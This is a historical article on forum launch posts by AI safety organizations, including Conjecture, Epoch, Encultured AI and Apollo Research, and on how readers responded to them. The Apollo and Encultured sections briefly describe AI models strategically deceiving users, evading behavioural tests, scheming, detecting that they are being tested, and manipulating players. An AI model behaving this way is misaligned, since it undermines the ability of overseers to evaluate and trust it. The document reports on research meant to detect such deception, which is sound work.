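# Launch announcement posts by new AI safety organizations on LessWrong and the EA Forum

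## What a launch post is, and how the practice began (2012 to 2021)

A launch post is a forum post in which a new organization introduces itself. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, founders usually publish theirs on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum or both. Typical titles are "Announcing X", "Introducing X" and "We are X". Many of the researchers, donors and job-seekers they hope to reach read at least one of these sites.

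Launch posts are optional and have no set template, but founders tend to describe a research agenda, the team, and a theory of change, which is an account of how the work is supposed to lead to the result the organization wants. Many also state how much more money they need, list open jobs, and ask readers for feedback. The Center for AI Policy put "& we're hiring!" in the title of its August 2023 post. Posts under LessWrong's *Project Announcement* tag range from one-minute notices to a 24-minute essay.

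Reception is just as uneven. A launch post gives strangers a chance to criticize a plan, but quite often they don't. The Center for AI Policy's post drew 50 comments. The London Initiative for Safe AI's post, a nine-minute read published in February 2024, received 98 points, but the tag page lists no comments on it.

### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well. He had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and his essays attracted people who cared about both reasoning and AI. That is the main reason LessWrong has so much writing on AI. The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, a narrower venue for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. Everything published there automatically appears on LessWrong too.

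The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. AI safety is one of the movement's several causes. Anyone can post without permission, although a moderator checks each newcomer's first contribution for spam. The EA Forum's guide for new writers lists several reasons to post, including getting feedback, getting noticed and finding collaborators, all of which apply to founders.

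Readers on both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. A post's karma and recency determine how long it stays near the top of the page. According to LessWrong's FAQ, votes count for more when they come from users with more karma of their own, so whether a few established members upvote a launch post in its first hours can greatly affect its visibility. Comments also make a post more visible, because LessWrong's homepage has a feed of recent discussion that generally includes every kind of post.

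Founders often cross-post, or publish the same text on more than one site. Each copy has its own votes and comments, so the organization may have to answer two sets of questions, and someone who reads only one copy can miss the best objection on the other.

### Leverage Research, January 2012

An early case is "Introducing Leverage Research", which appeared on LessWrong on 9 January 2012 and has 41 points and 34 comments in the site's archive. Leverage was only partly an AI safety group. Its founder, Geoff Anders, had more than twenty people around him, whose interests ranged from psychology and rationality training to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, posted the announcement at Anders's request and then questioned him in the comments.

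Muehlhauser doubted the method behind Connection Theory, Anders's own theory of psychology, which received much of the early attention. The theory holds that people have a few fundamental goals, which Anders called intrinsic goods, and form their beliefs partly to keep those goals within reach. Muehlhauser objected that the work on it cited almost no cognitive science and seemed to rest on folk psychology, philosophical considerations and personal anecdote. He asked how much Leverage depended on the theory and how far other members shared Anders's approach. He said he was asking in public because his recent experience at the Singularity Institute had taught him that it was better to face such concerns directly than to leave them unanswered.

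Anders replied that he guessed two or three members shared his views on method. He said that Connection Theory did not cover emotions, that some colleagues did not use it, and that Leverage could find other psychological tools if it failed. He also said he believed the theory was false and cared about whether it was useful. Muehlhauser pointed out that this sounded very different from the opening of Leverage's own page on the theory, and suggested a rewording. The criticism was minor, but it shows how a launch post can help a sympathetic reader notice a mismatch between what an organization has published and what its founder thinks.

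Another reader asked whether anyone could falsify the theory. The only way to learn a person's intrinsic goods is to watch what the person does, which is also what the theory is meant to predict. If a prediction fails, a defender can always reply that the person had different goods all along. Anders replied that a practitioner first charts one person's beliefs and goals, then derives a prediction from the chart. His example was a man who sometimes played video games without trying to get better at them. The chart implied that he would stop playing this way once he believed he was stably able to be cool. If he reported that belief and carried on as before, the theory would be wrong. Anders conceded that people can rescue almost any theory by adding assumptions, and said that having to keep revising what they took a person's intrinsic goods to be was a warning sign.

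As evidence, he then said that he had worked more than 13 hours a day for more than two years, with only occasional days off. He credited Connection Theory for this and expected Leverage to reproduce the effect in others. If it could not, he wrote, "that'll be obvious to us and everyone else."

Readers were largely unconvinced. One said that self-help techniques often work for their inventor but for few other people. Another asked about the quality of the work, since tidying a closet for 13 hours is easier than reading dense papers for that long. Anders said he could usually do any kind of work, though detailed writing sometimes got harder in the last couple of hours. The claim was testable in principle, but he had not set a date, number of people or comparison group, so nobody outside Leverage could have said when the test was over. Someone eventually wrote "Any updates?" and got no reply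 in the thread.

The argument moved to a separate post about Leverage's plans, which went up the next day and drew 89 comments, far more than the launch post. Commenting on a later critique, the researcher leading the work on Connection Theory called the skeptical position reasonable and agreed that the existing documents did not make a persuasive case.

About a decade later, a former member suggested that the LessWrong community had never properly considered the theory, perhaps because it was uncomfortable with ideas from outside. A commenter reread the old threads and disagreed, saying that a well-placed insider had introduced the theory and critics had engaged with it in detail. Yudkowsky had asked what it predicted that mainstream cognitive science did not. Anders had replied, roughly, that it made no general predictions, only specific ones about a person whose beliefs someone had already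 mapped. Another critic answered that anyone who collects that much information about a person will predict them fairly well, whether or not the theory is true. The commenter concluded that the theory "just failed to impress the audience" and that Leverage then stopped trying to persuade it.

Anders gave a compatible account when he apologized on the EA Forum for Leverage's lack of transparency. He wrote that Leverage had done more public engagement in 2011 and 2012 but had not really succeeded in getting people to understand it, so he had decided to focus on research. Despite the cool reception, Leverage spent $2.02 million from 2012 to 2016, by one outside count, and its wider network included around 40 people by 2019. LessWrong's page on Leverage describes its successor as a five-person organization that studies and supports early stage science.

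The thread exposed real weaknesses early, but it is harder to show that it changed anything. Anders promised to add the question about falsifiability to an FAQ, and he later said the lesson he drew was to engage less.

### Why LessWrong keeps launches off its Frontpage

LessWrong sorts posts into two categories, Frontpage and Personal Blog, and launch posts normally go into Personal Blog. The main list shows only Frontpage posts unless a visitor ticks a box to include Personal Blog posts. Visitors can also find Personal Blog posts through an author's profile, the full archive or the recent-discussion feed.

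A moderator stated the rule under a post by RAISE, a project that had grown out of a LessWrong group in the Netherlands. RAISE wanted to produce lessons in AI safety and was seeking funds to become a charity. The moderator called the project excellent but moved the post off the Frontpage, adding that fundraising posts from MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality had also been moved. A reader later asked whether the rule still applied and why it existed, since it seemed likely to make new initiatives much harder to get started.

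The moderator's first concern was newcomers. Announcements tend to assume that readers know who everyone is, which creates an in-group feeling, and people who reason well should feel welcome without having many social connections. Requests for donations made this worse, because someone who sees one on first arriving at a site will suspect, with some justification, that the rest of the content is there to promote the organizations. Yudkowsky had apparently thought the same, and had kept announcements and appeals off the site while he wrote its founding essays. The moderator later added that hardly any organizational announcement is worth reading after a year or two, and that the Frontpage is for writing that lasts.

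The moderator thought new projects suffered little harm, because most people with enough background to care about an announcement have set their homepage to include Personal Blog posts. The moderator also thought a site where readers don't feel spammed is a better place to launch something. The reader accepted this.

This answer works reasonably well for a founder who wants to reach insiders, but less well for one who hopes to recruit people new to the field, because they have never changed the setting. A participant in a 2019 discussion estimated the average loss of visibility at around 30 percent, without showing data. A Personal Blog post can still do well, as Apollo Research's did in 2023 with 218 points. In the RAISE thread, a commenter from SurvivalAndFlourishing.org invited anyone with a new initiative in the area to apply to its first funding round.

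Others defended the rule for different reasons. In *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction*, a moderator who had just moved a different post said the aim was a clearly bounded space where users would not run into internal or political disputes. A later defender argued that the status of powerful organizations can distort a discussion, and that comments from staff at well-known AI safety groups already seemed to get more traction because of the names attached. The same person admitted that the categories were under strain as AI news increased, and that the label "Personal" might play down important posts too much.

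The rule appears to hold in 2026, though it isn't written as a flat ban. LessWrong's September 2026 FAQ requires a Frontpage post to be broadly relevant to the site's interests, not be about recent events, and try to explain rather than persuade. A founder's appeal for staff and money would be unlikely to meet the last two requirements. Moderators also pick roughly three Frontpage posts a week as Curated posts and email them to subscribers, but the FAQ describes these as "basically never organizational announcements". Launch posts therefore miss an email list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, typically over half of whom opened the email.

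### The EA Forum and the Happier Lives Institute

The EA Forum adopted LessWrong's software and the name "Frontpage", but its moderators used different criteria for what belonged there. As of May 2019, *The Frontpage/Community distinction* reserved the Frontpage for ideas about doing good that would interest people with no ties to the movement. Under this written policy, launch posts belonged in a separate Community section, which was for organizational updates, including posts along the lines of "we just started this project and would like feedback".

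Readers tested this in June 2019, when the philosopher Michael Plant announced the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies happiness, not AI. One reader argued for an exception. He wrote that the launch of a new organization interests newcomers as well as insiders, especially when nobody else in the movement works professionally on its subject, and that Plant's reputation was another reason to feature the post prominently.

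The moderator, who had already put the post on the Frontpage, rejected the argument from reputation because posts were categorized by content. A detailed post explaining a specific approach to doing good qualified for the Frontpage, and this one did that "while also happening to be about a new organization". Only some future launch posts would qualify.

In his reply, the reader acknowledged a problem with his own proposal. Anyone can announce a new project and claim to share the movement's principles, and if moderators promote such posts, visitors may take the placement as official approval, whatever the moderators intend. He had vouched for Plant for that reason. The moderator doubted that people read the categories this way. By the moderator's figures, the homepage got roughly ten times the traffic of the Community page, yet seven of the twelve most viewed posts that June were Frontpage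 and five were Community, partly because so many readers arrived through social media and newsletters.

Those figures support the moderator's position on visibility, since a post with an audience elsewhere does not need the homepage. They do not show whether placement looks like endorsement. The content test also has a side effect that neither of them mentioned. It rewards founders who explain their reasoning at length, and these founders give readers the most to argue with.

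### The Alignment Research Center, April 2021

Some founders had an audience of their own. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, announced the Alignment Research Center on his personal blog on 27 April 2021. Christiano (2021), *Announcing the alignment research center*, is a few short paragraphs long. The center would work on intent alignment, which means training AI models to be helpful and honest instead of trying to deceive or manipulate people. Christiano was its only staff member. He hoped to build a small team to do theoretical work, and later to test the resulting techniques and help leading AI labs adopt them. He linked a short form for anyone who might want to join, but did not ask for money.

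Christiano cross-posted the announcement to LessWrong, where early comments offered good wishes and asked which parts of theoretical computer science would be useful. Harder questions came a few days later, in an "ask me anything" thread (AMA) that he ran on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong on 30 April and 1 May. One reader told him to suppose that, a century later, his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the world, and to explain what had happened (Christiano, *AMA*). He thought the most likely explanation was that he had crowded out people who would have done the job better. He also listed giving social cover to irresponsible projects and speeding up the arrival of dangerous AI. He saw about a 50-50 chance of finding an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that looks, on paper, as if it should just work, and said that most people around him thought this much less likely. He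 expected to start by hiring people who wanted to do his kind of theory, and did not know where the center would go after that.

In mid-2026 Christiano was still executive director of the Alignment Research Center, which was still doing theoretical research, by then on formal explanations of how neural networks produce their behavior.

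## The launches of 2022: Conjecture, Epoch and Encultured AI

Christiano's organization launched with one employee and did not ask for money. A year later, three larger teams announced their launches within about four months, and each had a plan that readers could easily object to. Conjecture had taken venture capital, Epoch published data on how fast AI was growing, and Encultured AI wanted to make a video game.

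### Conjecture, April 2022

Connor Leahy announced Conjecture on LessWrong on 8 April 2022. He and his co-founder Sid Black came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained large language models and released them publicly. The third founder, Gabriel Alfour, had run a company that developed cryptocurrency software. The founders believed that existing machine-learning methods would probably lead fairly soon to the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most kinds of work. They wanted an alignment lab in London that could grow quickly.

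Conjecture was a for-profit company, and Leahy's post named seven of its investors, including the founders of the payments company Stripe and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX was then a major source of money for effective altruism. Leahy asked readers for feedback and job applications, not donations. Conjecture offered pay competitive with the big technology companies and accepted Alignment Forum posts as applications, so people could apply with work that other researchers had already read.

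Leahy wrote that the founders kept "complete control of the company", and a reader asked whether shareholders could sue if Conjecture acted against their financial interests. The reply, which did not address lawsuits, was that the founders held a supermajority of the voting shares and the whole board, and had told investors they intended to keep both indefinitely. The board had only one seat, held by a founder.

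They also asked about secrecy. Conjecture's policy was non-disclosure by default because of information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. Leahy thought serious alignment work would almost certainly produce ideas that also make AI more powerful, since current models are limited partly by not reliably doing what people want. Asked how this fitted with EleutherAI's openness, he said EleutherAI had never released everything, but agreed that the new policy was something of a change. Nobody can take back an idea once it has spread, so he wanted Conjecture to decide deliberately what to publish, with advice from alignment researchers outside the company.

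LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page lists the announcement with 197 points and 25 comments. On the EA Forum, Conjecture posted only a short summary with a link, which got 31 points and no comments.

The hardest questions came over the next two days, in a thread opened by adamShimi (2022), *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*. In the highest-scoring one, the user Ofer quoted Conjecture's website, where the company described itself in capital letters as an AGI company. If AI companies are racing one another, a new entrant may make the others hurry, so Ofer asked how Conjecture would avoid that and how it would prove to the others that it wasn't competing.

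Leahy conceded the first point, writing that the website copy was "overzealous" and that Conjecture would change it shortly. This was the only clear case in the thread of a reader getting the company to promise a change. He could offer little as proof beyond public statements and consistent behavior, and he invited better ideas. Ofer had also asked whether the AI safety community approved. Leahy said he had discussed the company with many researchers and funders for close to a year, and that some had worried about its for-profit status and the founders' history at EleutherAI. He considered approval a useful signal, but he expected others to be less enthusiastic than they should be because he thought his research directions were undervalued.

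Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked why Conjecture needed products. Donors in effective altruism seemed to have plenty of money, products take a lot of work to build and maintain, and profitable ones are especially likely to speed up a race. Leahy answered each point:

- **Donors:** Philanthropic funders attached more conditions than venture capitalists did, and they had not generally been willing to give an unproven team the eight-figure sum he wanted. He added that $200 million a year from donors for alignment work would change his strategy.
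- **Effort:** Largely separate teams would build the products on top of Conjecture's internal models, so the products would not compete much with alignment research.
- **Racing:** Existing AI was already so capable that a company could make a large profit without pushing the frontier.

Perez was relying partly on FTX, which collapsed that November, so Leahy's caution about the reliability of donors looks better in hindsight. Leahy also told another reader that he expected the product side to be "easy", with opportunities "falling from the sky like candy", and that optimism now looks worse.

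Perez also asked why the founders had not joined an existing organization. Others already had the computing infrastructure, Perez argued, and separate groups, especially secretive ones, find it harder to share ideas. Leahy replied that their agenda was too different for them to join another lab and ask for a team, and that training their own models would let them run controlled experiments, such as following how a model changes during training.

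Non-disclosure limited what the AMA could achieve. Charlie Steiner asked whether interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what is happening inside a model, would still work on more general systems that act in the world. Leahy said yes, but that explaining why might be an information hazard, so he would first submit the explanation to Conjecture's internal review. Someone later asked what the review had decided and got no reply, so readers could not judge his answer to a question about the core of the research plan. Leahy also pledged to stay in control of Conjecture and steer it responsibly. Ofer asked whether he really meant this as a pledge and whether he could hand control to someone else, but got no reply either.

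The thread attracted at least one possible donor, who was considering gifts of $100,000 to $1 million to AI safety and asked whether Conjecture was looking for money. Leahy suggested talking privately, and the thread does not record the outcome.

### The 2023 critique and the end of Conjecture

Conjecture grew from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023. It published its information-hazard policy in July 2022. In *Conjecture*, published that November, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reviewed their first eight months and acknowledged several mistakes, including putting too much effort into an essay that treated language models as simulators of many characters. LessWrong's Ben Pace praised them for separating "we shipped things we like" from "we made progress on alignment".

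Outsiders criticized Conjecture more harshly in June 2023. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* was written anonymously by a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. It argued that Conjecture's published research, even taken together, would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, and that the company had hired too fast for a team without a promising research direction. It recommended most other AI safety organizations over Conjecture as places to work, and advised funders not to support Conjecture until the company had addressed these concerns.

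Several of the critics' points continued arguments from the launch. They still saw no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. They thought any successful product would be easy to copy, and that a competitor with a better model could push Conjecture into training more powerful models of its own. They wanted voting control to pass to an independent board if the company grew past a set size. They also objected to the information-hazard policy, which gave only Leahy access to every project, because staff might be unable to tell whether the company as a whole was doing harm. By then Conjecture had moved to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow, but had published too little detail for the critics to evaluate the approach.

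The most serious charge was that Leahy and the company misrepresented themselves to funders and governments. The critics said their sources had asked for confidentiality, so readers could not check the charge and Conjecture could hardly rebut it. It deserves less weight than the criticism of Conjecture's research, because anyone could read the research.

Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. They agreed that the research output had been weak and said they had already written this publicly. They also said most of the content came from a confidential discussion with FTX's grantmakers in August 2022. The critics denied this, saying over 90 percent rested on public information and their own impressions, but they softened the tone and removed two details. Conjecture offered a public debate, but the critics declined for lack of time.

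Marius Hobbhahn, a founding member of Epoch who was by then leading Apollo Research, first called the advice against working at Conjecture unjustified. After a long exchange with another commenter, he accepted that the advice was appropriate, though he would have worded it differently. None of this happened in the comments on the launch post, and the most thorough public examination came 14 months after it was published, when Conjecture had research to read.

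Perez's point about how much work products take has held up fairly well. Conjecture released a transcription tool, Verbalize, in early 2023, and the critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products. Leahy could still be right about separate teams, because those people might never have done alignment research. But the products did not bring easy profits, and in August 2025 Conjecture was still looking for partners for Tactics, a programming tool based on cognitive emulation.

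In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. He moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, where he is US Executive Director, according to its *Connor Leahy* page. He had promised to keep control of the company and led it until it wound down, but it never became the large network of small research teams he had described in the AMA.

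### Epoch, June 2022

Epoch introduced itself on the EA Forum as a research organization that would study when and how transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Its seven founding members included Jaime Sevilla and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked together on a study of the computing power used to train more than 100 machine-learning models. The study had been published earlier that year with its data and an interactive chart. Readers could therefore judge Epoch's plan partly by finished work, which neither Conjecture nor Encultured could offer in the same way.

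Epoch planned to collect data on trends in machine learning over the previous two decades, explain those trends and extend them into the future. It also planned to build quantitative forecasting models with methods from economics and statistics. The trend data would supply numbers for the models, which would in turn show which trends most needed study.

Epoch wanted to hire two to four full-time people that summer, at salaries from $60,000 for entry-level roles to $80,000 for senior ones, and encouraged people who were unsure to apply. It did not ask for donations. Its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, an established research charity that received money and handled administration on Epoch's behalf.

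The main challenge to Epoch's announcement was again about information hazards. Unlike Conjecture, which planned to withhold most things, Epoch planned to publish, and one reader worried that this could excite people about building larger models. The announcement linked to an article in *The Economist* that displayed Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale". The reader stopped short of calling the article harmful, but asked how Epoch chose its topics and decided how to present them.

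Epoch answered in part that staff announced their intention to publish, which gave colleagues a chance to object. Another reader asked how often colleagues had objected and how often it had mattered. Epoch's representative recalled three in-depth conversations about particular pieces, none of which had substantially changed what Epoch published. In at least three other cases, Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to the subject.

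This answer was more useful than a general assurance that Epoch took the risks seriously. If objections never change the outcome of a review, the review might be a formality, or people might make the real decisions earlier, when they choose what to work on. Epoch claimed that the decisions came earlier, and the dropped projects are some evidence for this. But the figures came from memory and covered a very young organization, so they are weak evidence of what Epoch would do when caution required major sacrifices.

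The thread also contained a defense of openness. On this view, large companies already had enormous incentives to invest in AI, so a chart of past growth was unlikely to persuade them to invest much more, while people working on safety would gain from the best available estimates. The defense also held that the AI safety community had become too reluctant to discuss such things in public. The argument about incentives is plausible for the largest companies but weaker for smaller investors or researchers, who may not already know what the trends imply.

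Epoch also had to correct its post, which originally mentioned the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Epoch explained in a later note that it worked with individual researchers there but was not permitted to use the university's name to imply a close collaboration or partnership. The post still lists an MIT researcher, Neil Thompson, as an adviser.

The dispute over whether Epoch's work helped AI developers resumed in April 2025, when Besiroglu and two other former Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched a company called Mechanize. The company planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn to do people's jobs, and its stated goal was to automate the whole economy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, took the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on AI capabilities. The founders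 defended the company by arguing that automating labor would bring enormous economic growth and much higher living standards.

The 2022 question concerned what outsiders might do after reading Epoch's charts. Mechanize raised the separate problem of what Epoch's own staff might do with the expertise they had gained there. Reviewing each publication for hazards would not have prevented that. The departure of three people also does not show that Epoch's publications sped up AI.

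Epoch survived the episode and grew. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* listed more than 20 staff. Sevilla was executive director, and at least two others from the original seven, Anson Ho and Eduardo Infante-Roldán, still worked there.

### Encultured AI, August 2022

Encultured AI had the strangest plan of the three, which was to build a video game. It announced this on LessWrong and the EA Forum in mid-August, after two posts about its planning. Andrew Critch, a co-founder, was already well known to readers for his work on AI risk.

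The game was supposed to be both fun and a testing ground for AI. Many people would play in a shared world, and researchers could introduce an experimental AI. If it wrecked what players had built, or changed the culture of the game in ways they disliked, that would be a reason not to let it act on its own in the real world. Encultured hoped to eventually challenge leading labs to show that their AI could play in a way that people would endorse. The company argued that its commercial and safety goals were compatible, because a more enjoyable game would attract more players and so be a better test.

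The post listed principles for the company, such as rewarding cooperation and making sure characters in the game could not suffer. It invited people to get in touch about jobs but did not describe the game or give a budget or release date.

Some readers doubted that the test could work. An AI clever enough to be worth testing might realize that it was in a game, and its behavior there would then reveal little about what it would do elsewhere. With thousands of public players, it would be impossible to hide the game from the AI, which might also manipulate some of them. Restricting the game to a few experts would help with both problems, but might leave too little data to train on. Another reader thought the project would be valuable only if ordinary players met well-vetted models, while new ones stayed in a high-security version. This would have given the public game a much smaller role than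 Encultured described.

Another commenter doubted that the team could make a game. This commenter had tried and failed to make games for years, and had belonged to several small groups of beginners that collapsed within a month or two. The commenter argued that multiplayer games are very hard to make, and that people who want a game to change the world tend to have many ideas and little discipline. Encultured's website had plenty about AI but nothing about what players would do, and no job listing for a game designer. The commenter gave about an 80 percent chance that the team would be shocked by the difficulty and by its own lack of readiness, and would "give up within a year", and suggested building AI for existing game studios instead.

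The forecast was specific enough to be tested, which is rare in these threads, but it rested partly on a mistake, because the critic had missed that the team included a professional game developer. Another reader quoted the developer's biography from the team page. It said he or she had been a professional game developer since 1998, working on *Unreal Tournament* at Epic Games and then spending 12 years at Valve on games including *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. The biography appeared only after a click, though the words "Game Developer" were visible without one. The critic was surprised to have missed it, but still thought the pessimism had been reasonable given the information available at the time, and still had no idea what the game was about.

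The correction should have lowered the 80 percent forecast, because lack of experience was a large part of the case for it, but the other part, the missing design, still stood. For recruiting, a more worrying comment than the forecast came from a designer of games that mix cooperation and competition, who argued that people from established genres can badly underestimate how much thought a new kind of game needs. The designer knew Rust, a programming language, and might have been able to help, but had not applied because the website gave the impression that Encultured did not appreciate how hard design was.

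About two years after the launch, a reader reported that Encultured's blog now described a move into healthcare. The critic was therefore right that the team would abandon the game. It is less certain that this happened within a year, because the reader did not say when the change took place. The predicted reason, shock at how hard games are to make, is also unsupported. Encultured's posts before the launch had ranked healthcare close behind games, so the founders may have turned to their second choice for other reasons. A single forecast at 80 percent is also weak evidence of anyone's judgment.

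The same reader asked Critch for a postmortem on the game and asked whether another team should take up the idea or even start from Encultured's designs and prototypes. The thread contains no reply.

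## The launches of 2023: Apollo Research, Timaeus and Orthogonal

Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's founding members, started his own organization in 2023. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023), posted on LessWrong on 30 May, describes what the new London group would study, how this might make AI safer, how much money it could use and what could go wrong. The post takes about ten minutes to read and answers so many questions in advance that it is a good test of how much a careful launch post can achieve.

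### What Apollo told its readers

Apollo planned to test AI models for strategic deception, in which a model hides from its developers that it doesn't have the aims they intended. The founders thought that many routes to an AI catastrophe involve such deception, and that much other safety work depends on detecting it. A researcher can't tell whether a training method has made a model safer if the model may be pretending. Good tests would also give AI companies evidence about their own models and lawmakers a concrete example of the danger.

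Half of the research would go into behavioral evals, tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Apollo would divide deception into component abilities and test for each one. The other half would go into interpretability, because the founders expected that sufficiently capable models would eventually evade every behavioral test. Auditors would then have to look inside the models. Interpretability tools were not yet good enough for the most advanced models, so the two halves would run separately until Apollo could combine them. The interpretability team had two main bets and planned to scale up its experiments and "fail fast".

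Apollo described several ways its work could make AI safer. Other researchers could use its methods even if no AI company gave it access to a model. If companies did give access, Apollo could audit their models before release. Public demonstrations of dangerous abilities might shift the burden of proof to companies, which would then have to show that their models were safe, as drug makers do with new drugs. Apollo would also advise governments on technical questions. It promised that if its tools proved inadequate for auditing dangerous models, it would publicize this and argue against building such models.

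The founders also said that detecting deceptive models would not produce safe ones, and that someone would still have to solve the alignment problem. They thought good audits could give researchers many attempts at it instead of one, by catching failed attempts before they did any harm.

Apollo had enough money to start, but estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. It could use $4–6 million on top of its existing funds, an estimate it increased to $7–10 million on 4 June after changing its hiring plans. It would not hire until it had closed the gap, but interested readers could fill out a form.

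The post ended with answers to likely objections. One was that Apollo duplicated ARC Evals, the evaluations team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Apollo replied that ARC Evals tested for a wide range of abilities, mostly by observing models' behavior, while Apollo would study deception in depth and examine models' internals from the start. It added that a second team would be worth having even without these differences.

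Another objection was that testing for dangerous abilities could create a dangerous model, or show others how to make one. Apollo called this plausible, but thought the models of the time were too weak to cause the harms it feared. It planned to test mostly for ingredients of deception, such as whether a model has goals and understands its own situation. Apollo compared this to establishing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but can't build one. It would consider testing for deception directly if the risks seemed worth taking.

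### Praise on the forums, harder questions from donors

The LessWrong thread has 11 comments, and most of the commenters congratulated the team. The best question came from Orpheus16, who asked what happens after a test finds a dangerous ability. A test only protects people if someone has decided who must act on the result, and how. Lee Sharkey, a co-founder, agreed that people had neglected the question and mentioned forthcoming work by two researchers outside Apollo. A year later Apollo was writing a framework for when and how to respond to models that might be scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. Apollo did not say whether the comment had influenced this work.

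Lukas Finnveden asked whether Apollo would test models' ability to deceive or their inclination to do so. Hobbhahn said both, and gave an order of work that was not in the post. Apollo would first look for components of deception while giving the model a lot of help, then look for deception as a whole, and then repeat both steps with less and less help. After that, it would study which training methods made models more deceptive.

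M. Y. Zuo got no reply to a more basic question, which was why the team believed that detecting deception was the most important and most tractable step. The post had argued that it was important but said little about why it was tractable.

Apollo Research's cross-post of the announcement on the EA Forum got 158 points and four comments. One reader asked why Apollo had chosen to be a nonprofit when audits would probably be lucrative. The reply pointed to the section of the post that said Apollo hadn't made that choice. Apollo was considering becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. It might sell audits or interpretability tools, but the founders warned that trying to maximize profits from these would create "obvious perverse incentives". They would have preferred to be funded entirely by philanthropic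 or public money.

Apollo faced tougher questions that summer on Manifund, a site where donors discuss grants in public. Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* asked for about $600,000. Evan Hubinger, who was giving $100,000, worried that Apollo would grow too fast and that a small lab would struggle to get access to the best models. If so, its staff might do more good inside a large AI company. Another donor, Marcus Abramovitch, thought Apollo was expensive per person and wanted it to remain a nonprofit.

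Apollo defended its plans to grow by saying that it had more ideas than people to run the experiments, that several of its staff had managed researchers before, and that it could always pause after one round of hiring. It considered growing too slowly the greater risk, since a typical hiring round took three months. Its replies did not address Hubinger's worry about access to the best models. Readers of the launch post had raised neither worry, but they were well-wishers and did not have the reason to look for weaknesses that donors had when deciding how much to give.

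### Did the launch post bring in money and staff?

There is little public evidence that the launch post brought in Apollo's money. Apollo already had some funding by then, according to the post. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs, dated June 2023. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. The post may have attracted the grant, but the date is equally consistent with a decision that was already under way in May.

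Donors on Manifund gave fuller reasons. Hubinger and Tristan Hume together gave $300,000. Hubinger had mentored Hobbhahn in a training program and said that Apollo's agenda was close to the one he would have designed. Hume had met both Hobbhahn and Sharkey and pointed to their earlier research, which had contributed to work at Anthropic. Neither donor mentioned the launch post as a reason, but Apollo's appeal linked to it for readers who wanted more detail, which probably saved Apollo some explaining.

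Apollo said that several funders had given less, or expected to give nothing, because they assumed others would fill the gap. To correct this, it disclosed that it had raised about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from everyone else. That was enough to pay the existing team for about a year. It now thought it could use $5 million to $7 million in the first year and $10 million to $20 million in the second. Because these estimates changed so much within a few months, they are better evidence of the founders' ambition than of what the organization needs.

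The evidence on hiring is weaker. In a later hiring post on the EA Forum, an Apollo Research employee wrote that several interviewees had praised the organization's published account of its culture, and that its clarity had prompted them to apply. This is direct testimony that public writing can attract applicants, but that account described how Apollo's staff work together, which the launch post did not. The remark also covers only people who reached an interview, includes no numbers, and comes from an employer that was advertising jobs.

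Apollo had enough applicants. It told Manifund's donors that many talented people in AI safety could not find work. In its one-year review, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had lost strong candidates to industry because it could not make firm offers quickly enough or match their salary expectations. More publicity would not have solved either problem unless it also brought in money.

### The first year, and the change of legal form

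According to the same review, Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. At the UK government's AI Safety Summit, it showed that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive the person it was working for. It also did pre-release testing of OpenAI's service for customizing models and won a contract from the UK AI Safety Institute to build tests for deception. These projects match the demonstrations, audits and government work that the launch post described. They suggest that Hubinger's worry about access was too pessimistic, though testing one service is much less than a full audit with access to a model's internals.

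Apollo's interpretability research went less well. Apollo had tried to invent a new framework in about nine months, and the first experiments gave mostly negative results. It concluded that it had moved to large models before it understood small ones, which casts doubt on the launch post's plan to scale up quickly. It had kept its interpretability research private for six months, in case publication helped people build more powerful AI, and found that the lack of outside feedback did more harm than it had expected. It also regretted not appointing official advisers sooner. Readers of a launch post can't give such feedback, because they see only the plan, and Apollo's research had barely begun.

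Fundraising took far more of the Apollo leaders' time than they had expected, even though money had come from seven sources. Open Philanthropy later added a grant of $2,178,700. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put Apollo's publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024 at about $4.9 million as of late 2024. Apollo had become a well-known evaluator by then, but its funding had never come close to the upper figures in its appeals.

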